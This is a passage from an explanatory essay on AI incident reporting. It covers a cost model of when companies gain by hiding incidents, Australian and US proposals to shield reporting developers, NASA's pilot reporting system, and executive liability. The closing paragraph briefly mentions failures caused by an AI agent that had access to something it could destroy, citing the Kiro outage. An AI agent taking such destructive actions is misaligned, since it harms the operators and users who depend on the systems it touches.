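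A simple calculation shows when hiding an incident pays. Let L be what an incident would cost a company in damages and fines, d the chance that outsiders discover it anyway, and F an extra penalty for concealing it. Reporting is cheaper if

L < d × (L + F)

Suppose the liability L is $10 million and the chance of discovery d is 20%. The penalty for concealment has to exceed $40 million before reporting is cheaper. If the law halves the liability of companies that report promptly, the penalty only has to exceed $15 million. If outside inspectors instead raise the chance of discovery to 50%, a penalty above $10 million is enough. In this example, better inspection lowers the required penalty slightly more than halving liability does, and it does not reduce what victims can recover. The calculation leaves out reputation and employees' consciences, both of which can favour reporting.

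Governments are considering ways to protect developers who report AI incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), Australia's review suggests protecting developers who disclose incidents and near misses, as the country's "Limited Use" rules already do for cyberattacks. Those rules restrict how the government may use what a company tells its cyber security agencies, but regulators can still act on evidence they obtain elsewhere. In the United States, Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's site, reports that the White House task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents.

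Aviation has used a compromise of this kind for decades. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the regulator may still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. AI companies would be harder to protect this way because there are so few leading developers that readers could often identify one from an anonymous report.

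The Australian kind of protection seems best. It restricts how a company's report can be used but leaves the company liable for the harm. Broader immunity would let a company avoid regulatory penalties for careless testing by reporting promptly. Victims should keep their legal claims in any case, since they did not choose the risk.

Blameless review and legal liability also conflict less when the law holds the company responsible and the company protects its staff. Australia is considering such an offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable as well, because fines are too small to matter to firms that rich. Personal liability might make executives more careful, but it would also give the people with the most control over an internal review a reason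 to keep it vague. If lawmakers adopt personal liability, they should apply it to concealment and recklessness rather than to every serious mistake.

Blameless reviews are also harder when an agent caused the failure. Reviewers can protect the engineers by blaming everything on the AI, or protect the product by calling the failure user error, as Amazon did after the Kiro outage. Neither explains why the agent had access to something it could destroy, which is what companies can change.
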